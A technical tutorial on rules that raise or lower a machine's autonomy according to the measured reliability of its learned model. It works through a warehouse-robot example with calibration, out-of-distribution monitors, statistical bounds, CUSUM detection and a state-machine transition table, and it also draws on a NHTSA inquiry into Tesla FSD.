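# Rules that change a system's autonomy with the measured reliability of its model: how they are written, tested and certified

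## What an adaptation rule is

Many machines now contain a machine-learning model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions written by a programmer. The model may predict whether a robot's path is clear, or steer a car from camera images. Such models are often right, but nobody can list in advance all the cases in which they will be wrong. So engineers sometimes let the model act alone only while measurements show that its output is good enough. Otherwise, the machine slows down, requests human input, or hands control to simpler software. An adaptation rule is a written rule that specifies when each of these changes happens.

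### The parts of the rule

A warehouse robot illustrates the parts of an adaptation rule. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, simulated a robot that carries goods between waypoints and may meet another moving robot on the way. At each waypoint, a neural network (a type of machine-learning model) uses the other robot's relative position, speed, angle and turning rate to predict whether the two are on a collision course. Fan and Lin (2025), in *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, used the same design to study what happens when the network's predictions get worse.

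The *model* in this system is the collision predictor. The *autonomy controller* is separate software that determines how much the predictor may do without a person or a simpler program stepping in. The controller is always in one of a finite set of *modes*, each with its own permissions, such as whether the robot may drive based on a prediction. The *fallback* is the behaviour that takes over when the predictor loses its permission. It must be simpler than the model, and engineers must verify it separately, because a fallback with the same weaknesses would be no improvement. For example, the fallback could be to drive only when the proximity sensor detects no other robot.

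A *monitor* measures the running system. A *guard* is a condition on those measurements that must hold before the controller switches modes, for instance "the estimated share of missed collisions is above 19%". A switch to a mode with less autonomy is a *demotion*, and a switch to one with more is a *promotion*.

With these terms an adaptation rule is a function:

next mode = *f*(current mode, reliability estimate, state of the system)

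*Reliability* means the probability that the model's output is correct, or good enough for its purpose, under stated conditions. The controller can only estimate this probability from finite data, so its *reliability estimate* carries an error. The state of the system is everything else that affects the switch, such as whether the proximity sensor works, whether the robot is halfway between two waypoints, and whether a person is available. The current mode is also an input because the right response to an estimate can depend on it. For example, an estimated miss rate of 15% might be low enough for the robot to stay in its most autonomous mode but too high for it to return to that mode after a demotion.

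A mode is different from an action. When the network predicts a collision and the robot waits, the robot is acting on the prediction, and the system has not adapted. Both Calinescu's group and Fan and Lin use "controller" for the software that turns a prediction into moving or waiting. The autonomy controller is one level above that software and determines whether the system uses the prediction at all.

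The idea comes from several fields. Robotics and research on software agents supplied the term *adjustable autonomy*. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, which first appeared in 2002, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) define it as entities varying their own autonomy and transferring decisions to others, typically people, in key situations. They cite systems from the late 1990s that gave up control whenever uncertainty was high or a wrong decision could do significant harm. Their own trial, with office assistants that rescheduled meetings for a research group, exposed a weakness in such rigid rules, because an agent that hands a decision to a person and waits is stuck if the person does not answer. Control engineering contributed the backup controller, a simple, well-understood program that takes over from a more capable but less trusted one before the machine breaks a safety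 limit. Engineers now call this runtime assurance. Software engineering contributed the self-adaptive system, which Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015), in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*, divide into a managed system that does the work and a controller that changes it by applying adaptation logic. They add that the system's required properties have to hold before, during and after each adaptation, so a rule that selects only safe modes can still fail during the switch between them.

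### Three quantities that go by the name of reliability

Engineers use "reliability" for at least three different quantities, and a guard works quite differently depending on which of them it tests.

One is the *pre-deployment average*. The developers run the network over a test dataset and fill in a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network gave each possible answer for each true situation. Dividing each count by the total for its true situation gives the error rates. In Fan and Lin's worked example, the dataset held 210 real collision courses, of which the network missed 10 (4.76%), and 2,290 safe situations, of which it cleared 2,000 (87.34%). Calinescu and colleagues explicitly assume that the test data are representative of what the robot will meet, and the calculated rates converge to the true ones only as the dataset grows without limit. The average stays constant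 once the robot is in service, so a rule that tested nothing else would never change mode. Developers can instead use the average to choose the starting mode and the thresholds.

The *window average* is the same sort of count over recent cases from actual operation. Fan and Lin keep the last 1,000 cases and treat an accuracy below 90% as a sign of *distribution shift*, a change in the inputs that makes earlier measurements unrepresentative. The window average changes while the robot works, but it lags because old cases dilute new ones, and someone or something has to establish the right answer in each case afterwards.

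*Per-input confidence* concerns a single prediction. Calinescu's group attach checks to the network that return true for an input if the network is likely to be right about it, and false otherwise. One check requires a calibrated confidence score above a minimum. The other certifies that small changes to the input would leave the answer unchanged. Predictions that passed were much more likely to be correct than those that failed, and large shares of the test data passed. The group also describe a driving system by Michelmore and others that switches to fail-safe actions whenever the uncertainty of a steering or speed command exceeds a preset threshold.

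To turn a check's true-or-false result into a probability, Calinescu's group splits the test dataset by the results of the checks and computes a separate confusion matrix for each part; with *n* checks there can be 2^*n* parts. Per-input confidence therefore depends on the pre-deployment average, and a shift in the inputs can make both inaccurate. A network can also be wrong but produce a high confidence score for an input unlike anything in its training data. Only the window average compares predictions with what then happened, which is a good reason to accept its delay.

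The choice of which measure to average also matters. Fan and Lin's 90% threshold applies to accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct. By their counts, the network in the worked example starts with 2,200 correct answers out of 2,500, or 88%, which is below the threshold. A network that answered "safe" every time would have scored 91.6% on the same data and passed, while missing every collision. A guard meant to limit collisions should therefore test the rate of missed collisions rather than overall accuracy. Fan and Lin also start a repair if the robot's safety or travel time breaks its specification.

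### Fixed rules and rules that learn

The reliability estimate may change from hour to hour, but the rule *f* ordinarily stays as its designers wrote it. The word "adaptation" can mislead here because it refers to changes in the mode, not in the rule.

Some systems do change the rule. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) describes competence-aware systems, which use human feedback to learn where they are competent and converge on the best level of autonomy for each situation. Such a robot might ask for help in March and act alone in the same circumstances in June, because the feedback in between changed the mapping from situation to autonomy. A follow-up, *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), deals with a failure of this design. The robot's model of its surroundings had a fixed list of features, and if people's approvals depended on a feature missing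 from the list, their feedback looked inconsistent, which led to low competence and extra work for the human. Letting the system add features while it ran led to higher competence and a lower cost of operation than the standard version.

The advantage of a learning rule is that it can pick up distinctions no designer thought to write down. But each update changes the rule, so a proof about the old version doesn't cover the new one. A fixed *f* with a handful of modes and guards is finite, so people can check it case by case, once, before the system runs. For a learning rule, they would have to repeat the check after each update or prove something about every rule that the learning could produce, which is much harder.

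Fan and Lin's system mixes the two. Its triggers are fixed numbers. It retrains the network when window accuracy falls below 90% and adopts the new network only if it reaches 80% on test data. But the triggers lead to a new model and a recomputed controller, to which the old measurements no longer apply. The system also has no demotion. While a second copy of the software retrains, the first keeps predicting with the network that has just failed its check. This keeps the robot in service but lets a bad predictor steer it in the meantime. An adaptation rule in the strict sense would withdraw the predictor's permission first and let the retraining follow.

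### Does a car that slows in fog adapt to reliability?

A car that slows down in fog has, in a sense, different modes for different conditions. It follows an adaptation rule only if it slows because the measured reliability of its model has dropped.

Even a car with perfect perception has reason to slow down in fog, because other drivers see less and need more time. A rule such as "if visibility is under 100 metres, drive at most 50 km/h" is therefore a traffic rule applied by software. To test whether a rule responds to the weather or to the model's reliability, one can keep the fog the same and replace the perception model with a much worse one. The speed will stay the same if the rule responds to weather, but the car will slow further or hand over to the driver if it responds to reliability.

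Designers can sensibly use weather as a stand-in for reliability, but this makes the test harder to apply. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) estimates a network's errors from recorded sensor data separately for each environment condition. Given a table of such estimates, a rule can use "fog" to look up the miss rate in fog, which is a reliability estimate. A car with this rule passes the exchange test, but with a delay, because a worse model changes the car's speed only after someone measures the errors again and updates the table. This has to happen after each software update, and the table still has no entry for a condition that nobody thought to measure.

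A US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that perceives the road through cameras alone, shows why this difference matters. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into crashes in glare, fog and airborne dust. The opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), described the alleged problem as a failure to "react appropriately to reduced roadway visibility conditions", which is a failure to respond to the weather. NHTSA upgraded the inquiry in March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) instead alleges a fault in a monitor, FSD's "degradation detection system", which it describes as failing to "detect a degraded state" and to warn the driver.

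The inquiry covers an estimated 2.4 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla had begun work on an update to the detection system in June 2024, and by its own analysis the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed. The agency has not finished the inquiry or established a defect, but the findings suggest that the monitor was the weak part, since a demotion signalled just before impact comes too late to help.

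A later letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), covers both readings of the fog case. The agency asks how the car recognises that something obscures its view, and names confidence scores and sensor status as possible answers. It also asks for detection distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, which is effectively a request for the look-up table, and for any conditions the system cannot recognise. The letter's definition of reduced visibility also depends on the model, because it counts only what keeps the system from properly classifying objects or the way ahead. It excludes ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights can deal with.

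*Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü about version 15 of Tesla's FSD, says the update improves how the car adapts to bad weather and to speed limits in school zones. A school zone calls for low speed however well the cameras work. Seeing the car slow down in bad weather doesn't tell us whether that adjustment is of the same kind or depends on some measure of how well the model is doing.

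### The warehouse robot in numbers

The robot is simpler than the car, and a few lines of arithmetic are enough to find its threshold. This illustration uses a simplified robot and probabilities from Fan and Lin. Each time the robot attempts to move, another robot is near with probability 0.8. If one is near, moving would cause a collision with probability 0.25. The robot moves if no other robot is near or if the network classifies the move as safe. Otherwise it waits, and the next attempt has the same probabilities, independent of earlier attempts.

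Write *m* for the share of coming collisions that the network misses and *c* for the share of safe moves that it clears. An attempt then goes one of three ways:

- With probability 0.2 nothing is near, and the robot moves safely.
- With probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 another robot is near but the move would be safe. The robot moves in a share *c* of these cases.
- With probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 a move would end in a collision. The robot moves in a share *m* of these cases.

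Dividing the collisions by all the moves made, harmful ones included, gives

collisions per move = 0.2*m* / (0.2 + 0.6*c* + 0.2*m*)

With the first measurements, *m* = 0.0476 and *c* = 0.8734, the top line is 0.0095 and the bottom line is 0.7336. About 1.3% of moves end in a collision, and the robot needs about 1.4 attempts per move (1/0.7336).

Fan and Lin then suppose that the surroundings change. In the new window of cases, the network misses 92.31% of coming collisions and clears 83.33% of safe moves, so the formula gives 0.1846/0.8846, or about 20.9%. A robot with no network, which moved at every attempt, would collide on 20% of its moves. The network is now slightly worse than having none, because it holds the robot back in one safe encounter out of six but in only one dangerous encounter out of thirteen. At this clearance rate, the network is worse than none only if its miss rate exceeds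 87.5%.

These percentages come from the simplified robot. In Fan and Lin's model, the probability of avoiding a collision is 93.51% before the change and 78.78% after it. The second figure is close to the simplified robot's, but the first is considerably more pessimistic. The simplified robot helps explain the argument but does not show how safe their robot was.

The fallback is to ignore the network and move only when nothing is near. If the proximity sensor never errs, this prevents collisions whatever the state of the network, but the robot needs an average of five attempts per move. In a real warehouse the wait could be longer, since a robot that blocks the way now will probably still be there a second later. The robot's autonomy controller therefore has three modes.

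| Mode | When the robot may move | Collisions per move, first error rates | Collisions per move, later error rates | Attempts per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model mode | Nothing is near, or the network classifies the move as safe | 1.3% | 20.9% | 1.4 at first, 1.1 later |
| Clear-only mode | Nothing is near | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Stopped | Never | 0 | 0 | No moves |

Model mode is fastest in the later conditions, at 1.1 attempts per move, so a manager who looked only at throughput would see an improvement.

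Suppose the operator accepts a collision on at most 5% of moves. If *c* stays at 0.8734, then 0.2*m* ≤ 0.05 × (0.7240 + 0.2*m*), so *m* ≤ 0.19. The robot may therefore stay in model mode while the network misses at most about 19% of coming collisions, and must leave that mode if it misses more.

The threshold hardly depends on the clearance rate. If *c* fell to 0.8333, the threshold would drop only to 18.4%. It depends much more on the traffic. Fan and Lin keep the chance of a collision course at 25% throughout, yet 1,300 of the 2,500 cases in their second set, or 52%, were collision courses. That may only reflect how they constructed the example. But if the true share in the warehouse rose to 52%, the highest tolerable miss rate would fall from 19% to under 7%, so the same network could be within the limit in one warehouse and well over it in a busier one.

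With the assumed traffic, the robot's rule lowers its autonomy in two cases. If the estimated miss rate is above 19% in model mode, the robot switches to clear-only mode. If the proximity sensor fails in either of the moving modes, the robot stops, because both modes depend on that sensor. The robot's starting estimate of the miss rate, 4.76%, is based on ten missed collisions.

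## Measuring reliability well enough to act on it

The robot's starting estimate is well below the 19% limit, but it is based on only ten misses, all recorded before the robot entered service. Once the robot is working, the guard needs new evidence, and the evidence that arrives fastest tends to be the least informative. A confidence score is available before the robot moves but may be badly wrong in the conditions that matter. Actual misses are much harder to dispute, but it takes hundreds of attempts to collect enough of them.

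### Confidence scores

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that a model attaches to its answer. The scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers sort answers into bins by score, find the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. A common correction, temperature scaling, adjusts the scores without changing the answers by dividing the model's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities.

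Developers fit that constant on familiar data, and it may not suit new data. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) includes a test on Office-Home, a set of images in four visually distinct styles. The researchers trained a network on three styles and tested it on the fourth, holding out each style in turn. After temperature scaling, a conventionally trained network had a calibration error of 3.1% on familiar styles and 15.1% on the unseen one, while its accuracy fell from 63% to 34%. The paper's own training method, designed for such shifts, only reduced the error on the unseen style to 13.9%.

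Temperature scaling can also increase calibration error. On artificially corrupted small images, it raised the error of the same kind of network from 25.8% to 36.2%. But it cut the error from 12.2% to 6.2% on tissue images from unfamiliar hospitals, and from 15.0% to 3.6% on wildlife photographs from new locations. Designers need labelled data from the new conditions to find out whether it will help, and a guard that relies on confidence usually has none.

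Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models and compared correction methods on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a new X-ray scanner. Calibration under shift was better in models that started from a large pretrained network, and when the predictions of several models were averaged. For a single model, the most effective step was to add some unrelated images (photographs of textures) to the calibration data, labelled as equally likely to belong to any class. This often worsened calibration on familiar data, so a guard might give better warnings in unfamiliar conditions but have less reliable scores in familiar ones.

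Poor calibration matters less if the scores still rank right answers above wrong ones, because a few new labels are then enough to reset the threshold. But *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports that when biomedical questions became much harder, language models' confidence ranked their answers almost at random. A right answer had about a 50% chance of scoring higher than a wrong one, and no threshold can fix that. Results were better in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), where the shift was a change of language. Calibration error was 14% for the models' raw probabilities and 8% for the paper's method, although the shift voids that method's statistical guarantee.

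Averaging a model's confidence scores gives an estimate of its accuracy without labels, but *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), summarizing earlier work, reports that such estimates also degrade under natural shifts. A guard can therefore withhold permission for a single action when confidence is low, but high average confidence is weak evidence that the model still works.

### Unfamiliar inputs and checks on single inputs

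A monitor can test whether the input resembles the training data instead of measuring the model's confidence. This also takes effect at once, and it needs no labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that such a detector has to catch both single odd inputs and shifts in the data as a whole. Its main weakness is that a model can handle an unfamiliar input correctly or fail on one that looks ordinary.

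Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured the consequences with a network that locates the runway in images of a landing. They combined three monitors:

- a rule that the aircraft's position and attitude must lie within the intended approach
- a test of the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges against the training images
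- a comparison of values inside the network with those seen during correct detections

On 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways, the network was wrong about 20.2% of the images. The monitors together rejected about half of these errors, but they also rejected correctly handled images that made up 31.1% of the full set, so roughly three of every four rejections were mistakes. Dario's group concludes that this level of availability is too low for safety-critical use.

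Their tests on corrupted images show that detecting unfamiliar images is different from detecting errors. With light noise, the network was still right on 68% of images, yet the image test rejected nearly all of them. With a moderate "frosted" blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the same test caught less than a sixth of the errors. In heavy noise, the monitor inside the network caught under 6% of errors, presumably because the noise also disturbed the monitor's inputs.

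A detector trained on the model's actual failures can do much better on familiar data. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) studied a network that finds 64.3% of the people in a standard set of photographs. They added a gate that accepts only images on which the network seems reliable. When the gate was any of three standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs, the network found about 65% of the people in the accepted images. Their gate, trained to predict missed people, raised the figure to 84.5%. But when they kept the threshold set on familiar photographs and tested six sets of shifted images, including sketches, cartoons and bad weather, the average was 34.2% with their gate and between 30% and 33% with the standard ones.

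Robustness checks have a different gap, because a wrong answer that stays the same under small changes to the input still passes. They also have to run fast enough for the machine and suit the type of network. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) examines TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway. The researchers could not use a standard check, partly because they had no access to the network's training data, so they extracted rules that link certain of its internal values to large errors. Of 11,108 images, 82.1% passed. Accuracy on the aircraft's heading was 70.0% over all images and 76.0% over those that passed, so almost a quarter of the approved headings were still wrong.

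### Second sensors and human overrides

When a second sensor measures the same quantity in a different way, a large disagreement means that at least one of the sensors is wrong. The comparison is immediate and doesn't depend on the model's own confidence estimate. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an emergency-braking system with three distance sensors. The manufacturer guarantees the radar's accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's if the air is free of rain and snow. The third sensor, a camera with a learned model, has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings, so if the radar and laser are both within their error limits, the result is too, whatever the camera's reading.

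A guard can also use the two guaranteed sensors as the reference for scoring the camera within a fraction of a second, but only while the guarantees apply. In heavy snow, the laser and the camera may fail together, and if their errors happen to agree, the radar will look like the faulty sensor.

Human overrides are another signal of reliability. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) describes a monitor for an aircraft-taxiing network that can read pilot input and redundant sensors as well as the network's outputs and confidence values. It typically updates once or ten times a second. One of its rules raises an alarm if a large heading error lasts more than 10 seconds, and others can limit the number of bad outputs per minute, so that a brief dropout does not cause a demotion.

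An override comes only after a person has noticed the problem and reacted. It is also a poor label, because people may take over when they are uncomfortable or in a hurry, and may fail to intervene because they trust the machine. A week without overrides could mean that the model was right or that nobody was watching, so the controller can treat an override as grounds for demotion but shouldn't count a lack of overrides as a success.

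### Why the guard should test a bound

None of these quick signals measures the miss rate itself. To measure it, the controller needs labelled cases, and for the robot only the dangerous ones count, because a miss can occur only when a collision is coming.

Suppose the controller has seen five dangerous cases and the network caught them all. The point estimate of the miss rate is 0%, but a network that misses 19% would also catch all five with probability 0.81⁵, or about 35%. A guard that tests the point estimate would therefore give permission on almost no evidence. It should instead test an upper confidence bound, the highest miss rate that is still plausible given the data. For the original ten misses in 210 cases, the 95% upper bound is about 8%, still well below the limit.

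To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 19%, the robot needs *n* dangerous attempts without a miss, where 0.81ⁿ ≤ 0.05. The smallest such *n* is 15. One attempt in five is dangerous, so this takes about 75 attempts in total. Even a good network, with a true miss rate of 4.76%, has only about a 48% chance (0.9524¹⁵) of passing this test.

Longer tests can allow some misses and still give 95% confidence, provided the designers choose the length in advance:

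| Dangerous cases | Misses allowed | Attempts, on average | Chance that the 4.76% network passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 75 | 48% |
| 24 | 1 | 120 | 68% |
| 31 | 2 | 155 | 82% |
| 39 | 3 | 195 | 89% |

The *rule of three* approximates the upper bound for low failure rates. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*, the approximate solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. If the operator wanted at most one miss in 10,000 dangerous cases, the robot would need to handle about 30,000 such cases without a miss, which would take 150,000 attempts. A guard that works from live counts therefore cannot enforce such a limit soon enough to be useful.

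All these figures assume independent cases, but real cases often come in clusters. If another robot is stuck in the aisle, 15 attempts to pass it are closer to one independent case than to 15. Dario's group had the same problem with images of the same runway, which were so alike that the group never split them between training and validation data.

The burden of proof also depends on which bound the guard uses. A strict guard demotes as soon as the *upper* bound rises above the limit, when the data no longer show that the network is good enough. A lenient guard waits until the *lower* bound is above the limit, when the data show that the network is not good enough. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a lenient rule, due to Podkopaev and Ramdas, that raises an alarm when the lower bound on the error rate in service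 exceeds the upper bound on the original error rate plus a tolerance. With the robot's original bound of 8% and a tolerance of 11 percentage points, the limit would again be 19%. The lenient guard causes fewer needless demotions, but it leaves a bad network in charge until it has enough data. Where a miss can injure someone, the strict guard seems the better default.

### Checking after every case

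A 95% bound is wrong at most 5% of the time if the controller calculates it once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. The error rate can be higher if the controller checks after every case and acts on the first favourable result. Take a network that misses exactly 19% of dangerous cases. It has a 4.2% chance of passing a single test by catching all 15 cases, but a 35% chance of passing at least one of ten separate tests. If the controller waits for any run of 15 catches, the network will produce one after an average of about 119 dangerous cases.

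A *confidence sequence* fixes this. It is a series of bounds, one for each sample size, with at most a 5% chance that *any* of them is wrong. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) traces the practical versions to a betting argument, which is easy to work through using the robot as an example.

Imagine a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the network misses at least 19% of dangerous cases. Each catch multiplies the stake by 0.9524/0.81, or 1.176. Each miss multiplies it by 0.0476/0.19, or 0.251. If the miss rate is exactly 19%, the average multiplier is

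0.81 × 1.176 + 0.19 × 0.251 = 1

so the gambler gains nothing on average, and with a higher miss rate the gambler loses. A result called Ville's inequality states that a stake that never goes negative and cannot grow on average will *ever* reach 20 times its starting value with probability at most 1/20. The controller can therefore look after every case for as long as it likes, and reject the claim once the stake reaches 20.

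A miss no longer ends the test, and this requires only modestly more catches. Without a miss, the robot now needs 19 catches instead of 15, and each miss adds about eight and a half more. The 4.76% network practically always reaches the target eventually, after an average of about 35 dangerous cases, or 175 attempts.

This bet assumes that the miss rate stays the same. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a bound, built from known methods, that holds even if the risk drifts in an arbitrary way. With an observed average *A* after *n* cases, the upper bound is *A* + *B*/*n*, where

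*B* = √[(*n*/4 + *ρ*) × (2 ln(1/*δ*) + ln((*n*/4 + *ρ*)/*ρ*))]

Here *δ* is the permitted error probability, and designers choose the constant *ρ* in advance to make the bound tightest near a particular sample size. With *δ* = 0.05 and *ρ* = 3, the robot would need 65 catches without a miss to get below 19%, over three times as many as with the bet.

The more serious limitation is that the formula bounds the average risk *so far*. Suppose the robot has met 1,000 dangerous cases with a miss rate of 4.76%, and the surroundings then change so that the network misses 92.31%. The running average will not reach 19% until another 194 dangerous cases have passed, and the network will have missed about 179 of them. Confidence sequences suit questions that can be answered slowly, such as whether a model's record justifies its permission. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) notes that people already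 use them to monitor predictive risk, calibration and fairness. To detect a sudden failure, the controller has to give recent cases more weight.

### Detecting a change

The simplest way to do that is to have the robot collect a window of 50 dangerous cases, demote the network if it missed six or more, and then start again. The network that misses 4.76% of dangerous cases would be wrongly demoted in about 3% of windows, while a network exactly at the 19% limit would pass in about 7%. Demoting at five misses would reduce the 7% to under 3%, but raise wrong demotions to 9% of windows.

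A window takes about 250 attempts to fill, which is a long time to trust a failing network. The controller could instead check a sliding window after every case, and a network that misses 92.31% would then trigger a demotion after six or seven dangerous cases. But the windows would overlap, so the 3% would no longer apply. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* reports that its sliding-window monitor loses the time-uniform guarantee. The researchers set the monitor's alarm thresholds by simulating data without a shift, which controls false alarms only over a limited period.

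The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, is a method from industrial quality control that needs no fixed window. For the robot it works like this:

1. Start with a score of 0.
2. After each dangerous case, add 8 if the network missed it and subtract 1 if the network caught it.
3. If the score is below 0, reset it to 0.
4. Demote the network when the score reaches 30.

The 8 and the 1 come from comparing two hypotheses, a miss rate of 4.76% and one of 19%. A miss is about four times as likely under the second (0.19/0.0476), and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 1.38. For a catch, the logarithm of 0.81/0.9524 is −0.16. One miss therefore carries as much evidence as about eight and a half catches, which the rule rounds down to 8. The reset in step 3 prevents a long run of catches from offsetting later misses and hiding a failure.

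With a trigger of 30, the good network causes a false alarm about once in 3,900 dangerous cases, or nearly 20,000 attempts. Separate windows of 50 would cause one about every 1,600 dangerous cases. The CUSUM takes roughly 40 dangerous cases to respond if the miss rate rises to 19%, and between four and five if it rises to 92.31%. Lowering the trigger to 22 would shorten the 40 to about 28, but would cause a false alarm about every 830 dangerous cases. Designers can trade false alarms against delay by changing the trigger, but they need more informative data to reduce both.

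Even at its quickest, the CUSUM reacts only after at least four collisions, because each miss in model mode means that the robot drives into one. This is the best argument for the fast signals, despite their poor record. A detector of unfamiliar inputs can make the robot cautious within one attempt, and the labelled count can then be used to check whether the caution was justified.

### Late labels, missing labels and hidden groups

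So far we have assumed that every case gets a label immediately. If a supervisor instead reviews recordings at the end of the day, detection can take up to a day longer, and no statistical method can remove that delay.

Missing labels are worse, because they are rarely missing at random. When the network predicts a collision and the robot waits, no collision follows, whether the prediction was right or not. Unless the robot tracks where the other machine went, it sees its misses but cannot count its catches, and so cannot calculate a miss rate. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* examines a related case, in which feedback comes only from outputs that the system released. Under arbitrary shift, no procedure that ever releases anything can guarantee that it stays within its risk limit, because it can learn how risky a new kind of case is only by taking the risk. (What this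 means for a model that has already lost its permission belongs to the rules for promotion.)

Some monitors are designed to work without labels. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes alarms that count how often the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold in service and compare this with how often it did so in the original data on inputs where the model's loss was low. If high uncertainty has become much more common than these low-loss cases can explain, the risk has probably risen. The paper puts confidence sequences around the counts so that the controller can check them continuously. But the method depends on uncertainty still being linked to error, and that link failed for the biomedical questions.

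Finally, an acceptable average can hide a group of cases in which the model fails. Suppose one dangerous case in ten involves a new, low-built type of robot, and the network misses 90% of these but only 4.76% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is 13.3%, well within the limit. TaxiNet is a real example. Among images that passed the check, the network's accuracy on sideways position was higher overall (65.8% against 62.4%) but lower for aircraft slightly to the right of the centre line (62.8% against 65.8%).

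The remedy is to keep a separate count for each group that might matter, but this takes a lot of data. A type that makes up a tenth of dangerous cases needs about 750 attempts to produce 15 cases. If the controller tests ten groups, it has ten chances to approve a bad one by luck. To keep the overall chance of that error at 5%, it can allow each test only 0.5%, which raises the requirement to 26 cases without a miss, or about 1,300 attempts for that one group.

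## Writing the rule as a state machine

Once the monitor supplies a bound on the miss rate, the designers must specify how the controller will use it. They may start with a sentence like "reduce autonomy when the model is unreliable". A programmer would have to guess how to implement this, because it gives no figure for "unreliable", no deadline, and no instruction for a robot that has no estimate. To write the rule as a state machine, the designers must settle these questions by choosing a next mode for every situation the controller can meet.

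### The robot's transition table

The modes are the *states* of the state machine, and the controller starts in the *initial state*. At each step it reads its inputs and tests the guards for its current mode. When a guard is true, the controller moves to the mode listed for that guard and carries out an *action*, such as braking. If several guards are true, the controller follows the one with the highest *priority*. A transition table lists these transitions, one row per guard, and defines the function *f* in full.

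The warehouse robot's controller has four inputs:

- The proximity sensor works or has failed. It reports this directly to the controller.
- The monitor is sending signals, or has been silent for more than one second.
- The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is missing, stale (more than an hour old) or fresh.
- The operator is pressing the reset button, or not.

A missing bound needs its own entry. Many programming languages represent missing numbers with a special value called NaN, for which "above 19%" and "at most 19%" are both false, so a controller that demotes only when the bound is above 19% would never demote a robot that has no bound. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that a learned component explicitly report "unknown" or "degraded" when its assumptions fail, so that later software doesn't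 treat a doubtful value as a fact.

The initial mode is Stopped. Priority 1 is the highest, and the draft below contains two deliberate mistakes.

| Row | Current mode | Guard | Priority | Next mode | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model | Sensor has failed | 1 | Stopped | Brake, call operator |
| 2 | Model | Monitor is silent | 2 | Clear-only | Ignore network, call operator |
| 3 | Model | Bound is missing | 3 | Clear-only | Ignore network |
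| 4 | Model | Bound is fresh and above 19% | 3 | Clear-only | Ignore network |
| 5 | Model | Bound is fresh and at most 19% | 3 | Stay | None |
| 6 | Clear-only | Sensor has failed | 1 | Stopped | Brake, call operator |
| 7 | Clear-only | Monitor is silent | 2 | Stay | Call operator |
| 8 | Clear-only | Bound is missing, stale, or fresh and above 10% | 3 | Stay | None |
| 9 | Clear-only | Bound is fresh and at most 10% | 3 | Model | Use network |
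| 10 | Stopped | Sensor has failed | 1 | Stay | None |
| 11 | Stopped | Operator presses reset | 1 | Clear-only | Release brake |
| 12 | Stopped | Sensor works and operator does not press reset | 1 | Stay | None |

Row 9 has a stricter limit than row 5 so that the robot doesn't switch back and forth around a single threshold.

Row 2 covers a monitor that has stopped working. Its last bound stays in memory and can pass the age check for up to an hour, so the controller must also check that the monitor is still sending messages. Clear-only mode is a safe response only because the sensor reports its own failures directly to the controller. If those reports went through the monitor, the controller could not detect a sensor failure after the monitor stopped, and row 2 would have to lead to Stopped.

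Two guards can also be true at the same time. If the sensor fails in model mode while the bound is above 19%, row 1 requires a stop and row 4 requires clear-only mode, in which the robot would drive using the broken sensor. Row 1 applies because it has higher priority.

### Finding the gap and the conflict

Every adaptation rule has to pass two checks. *Completeness* means that in each mode, at least one guard is true for every possible input, even if the result is only an explicit "stay". *Determinism* means that the controller never has two different transitions to choose from. If *G*₁ to *G*ₙ are the guards for one mode, then

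- the rule is complete if *G*₁ ∨ *G*₂ ∨ … ∨ *G*ₙ is always true (∨ means "or")
- the rule is deterministic if *G*ᵢ ∧ *G*ⱼ is always false for any two rows with the same priority and different results (∧ means "and").

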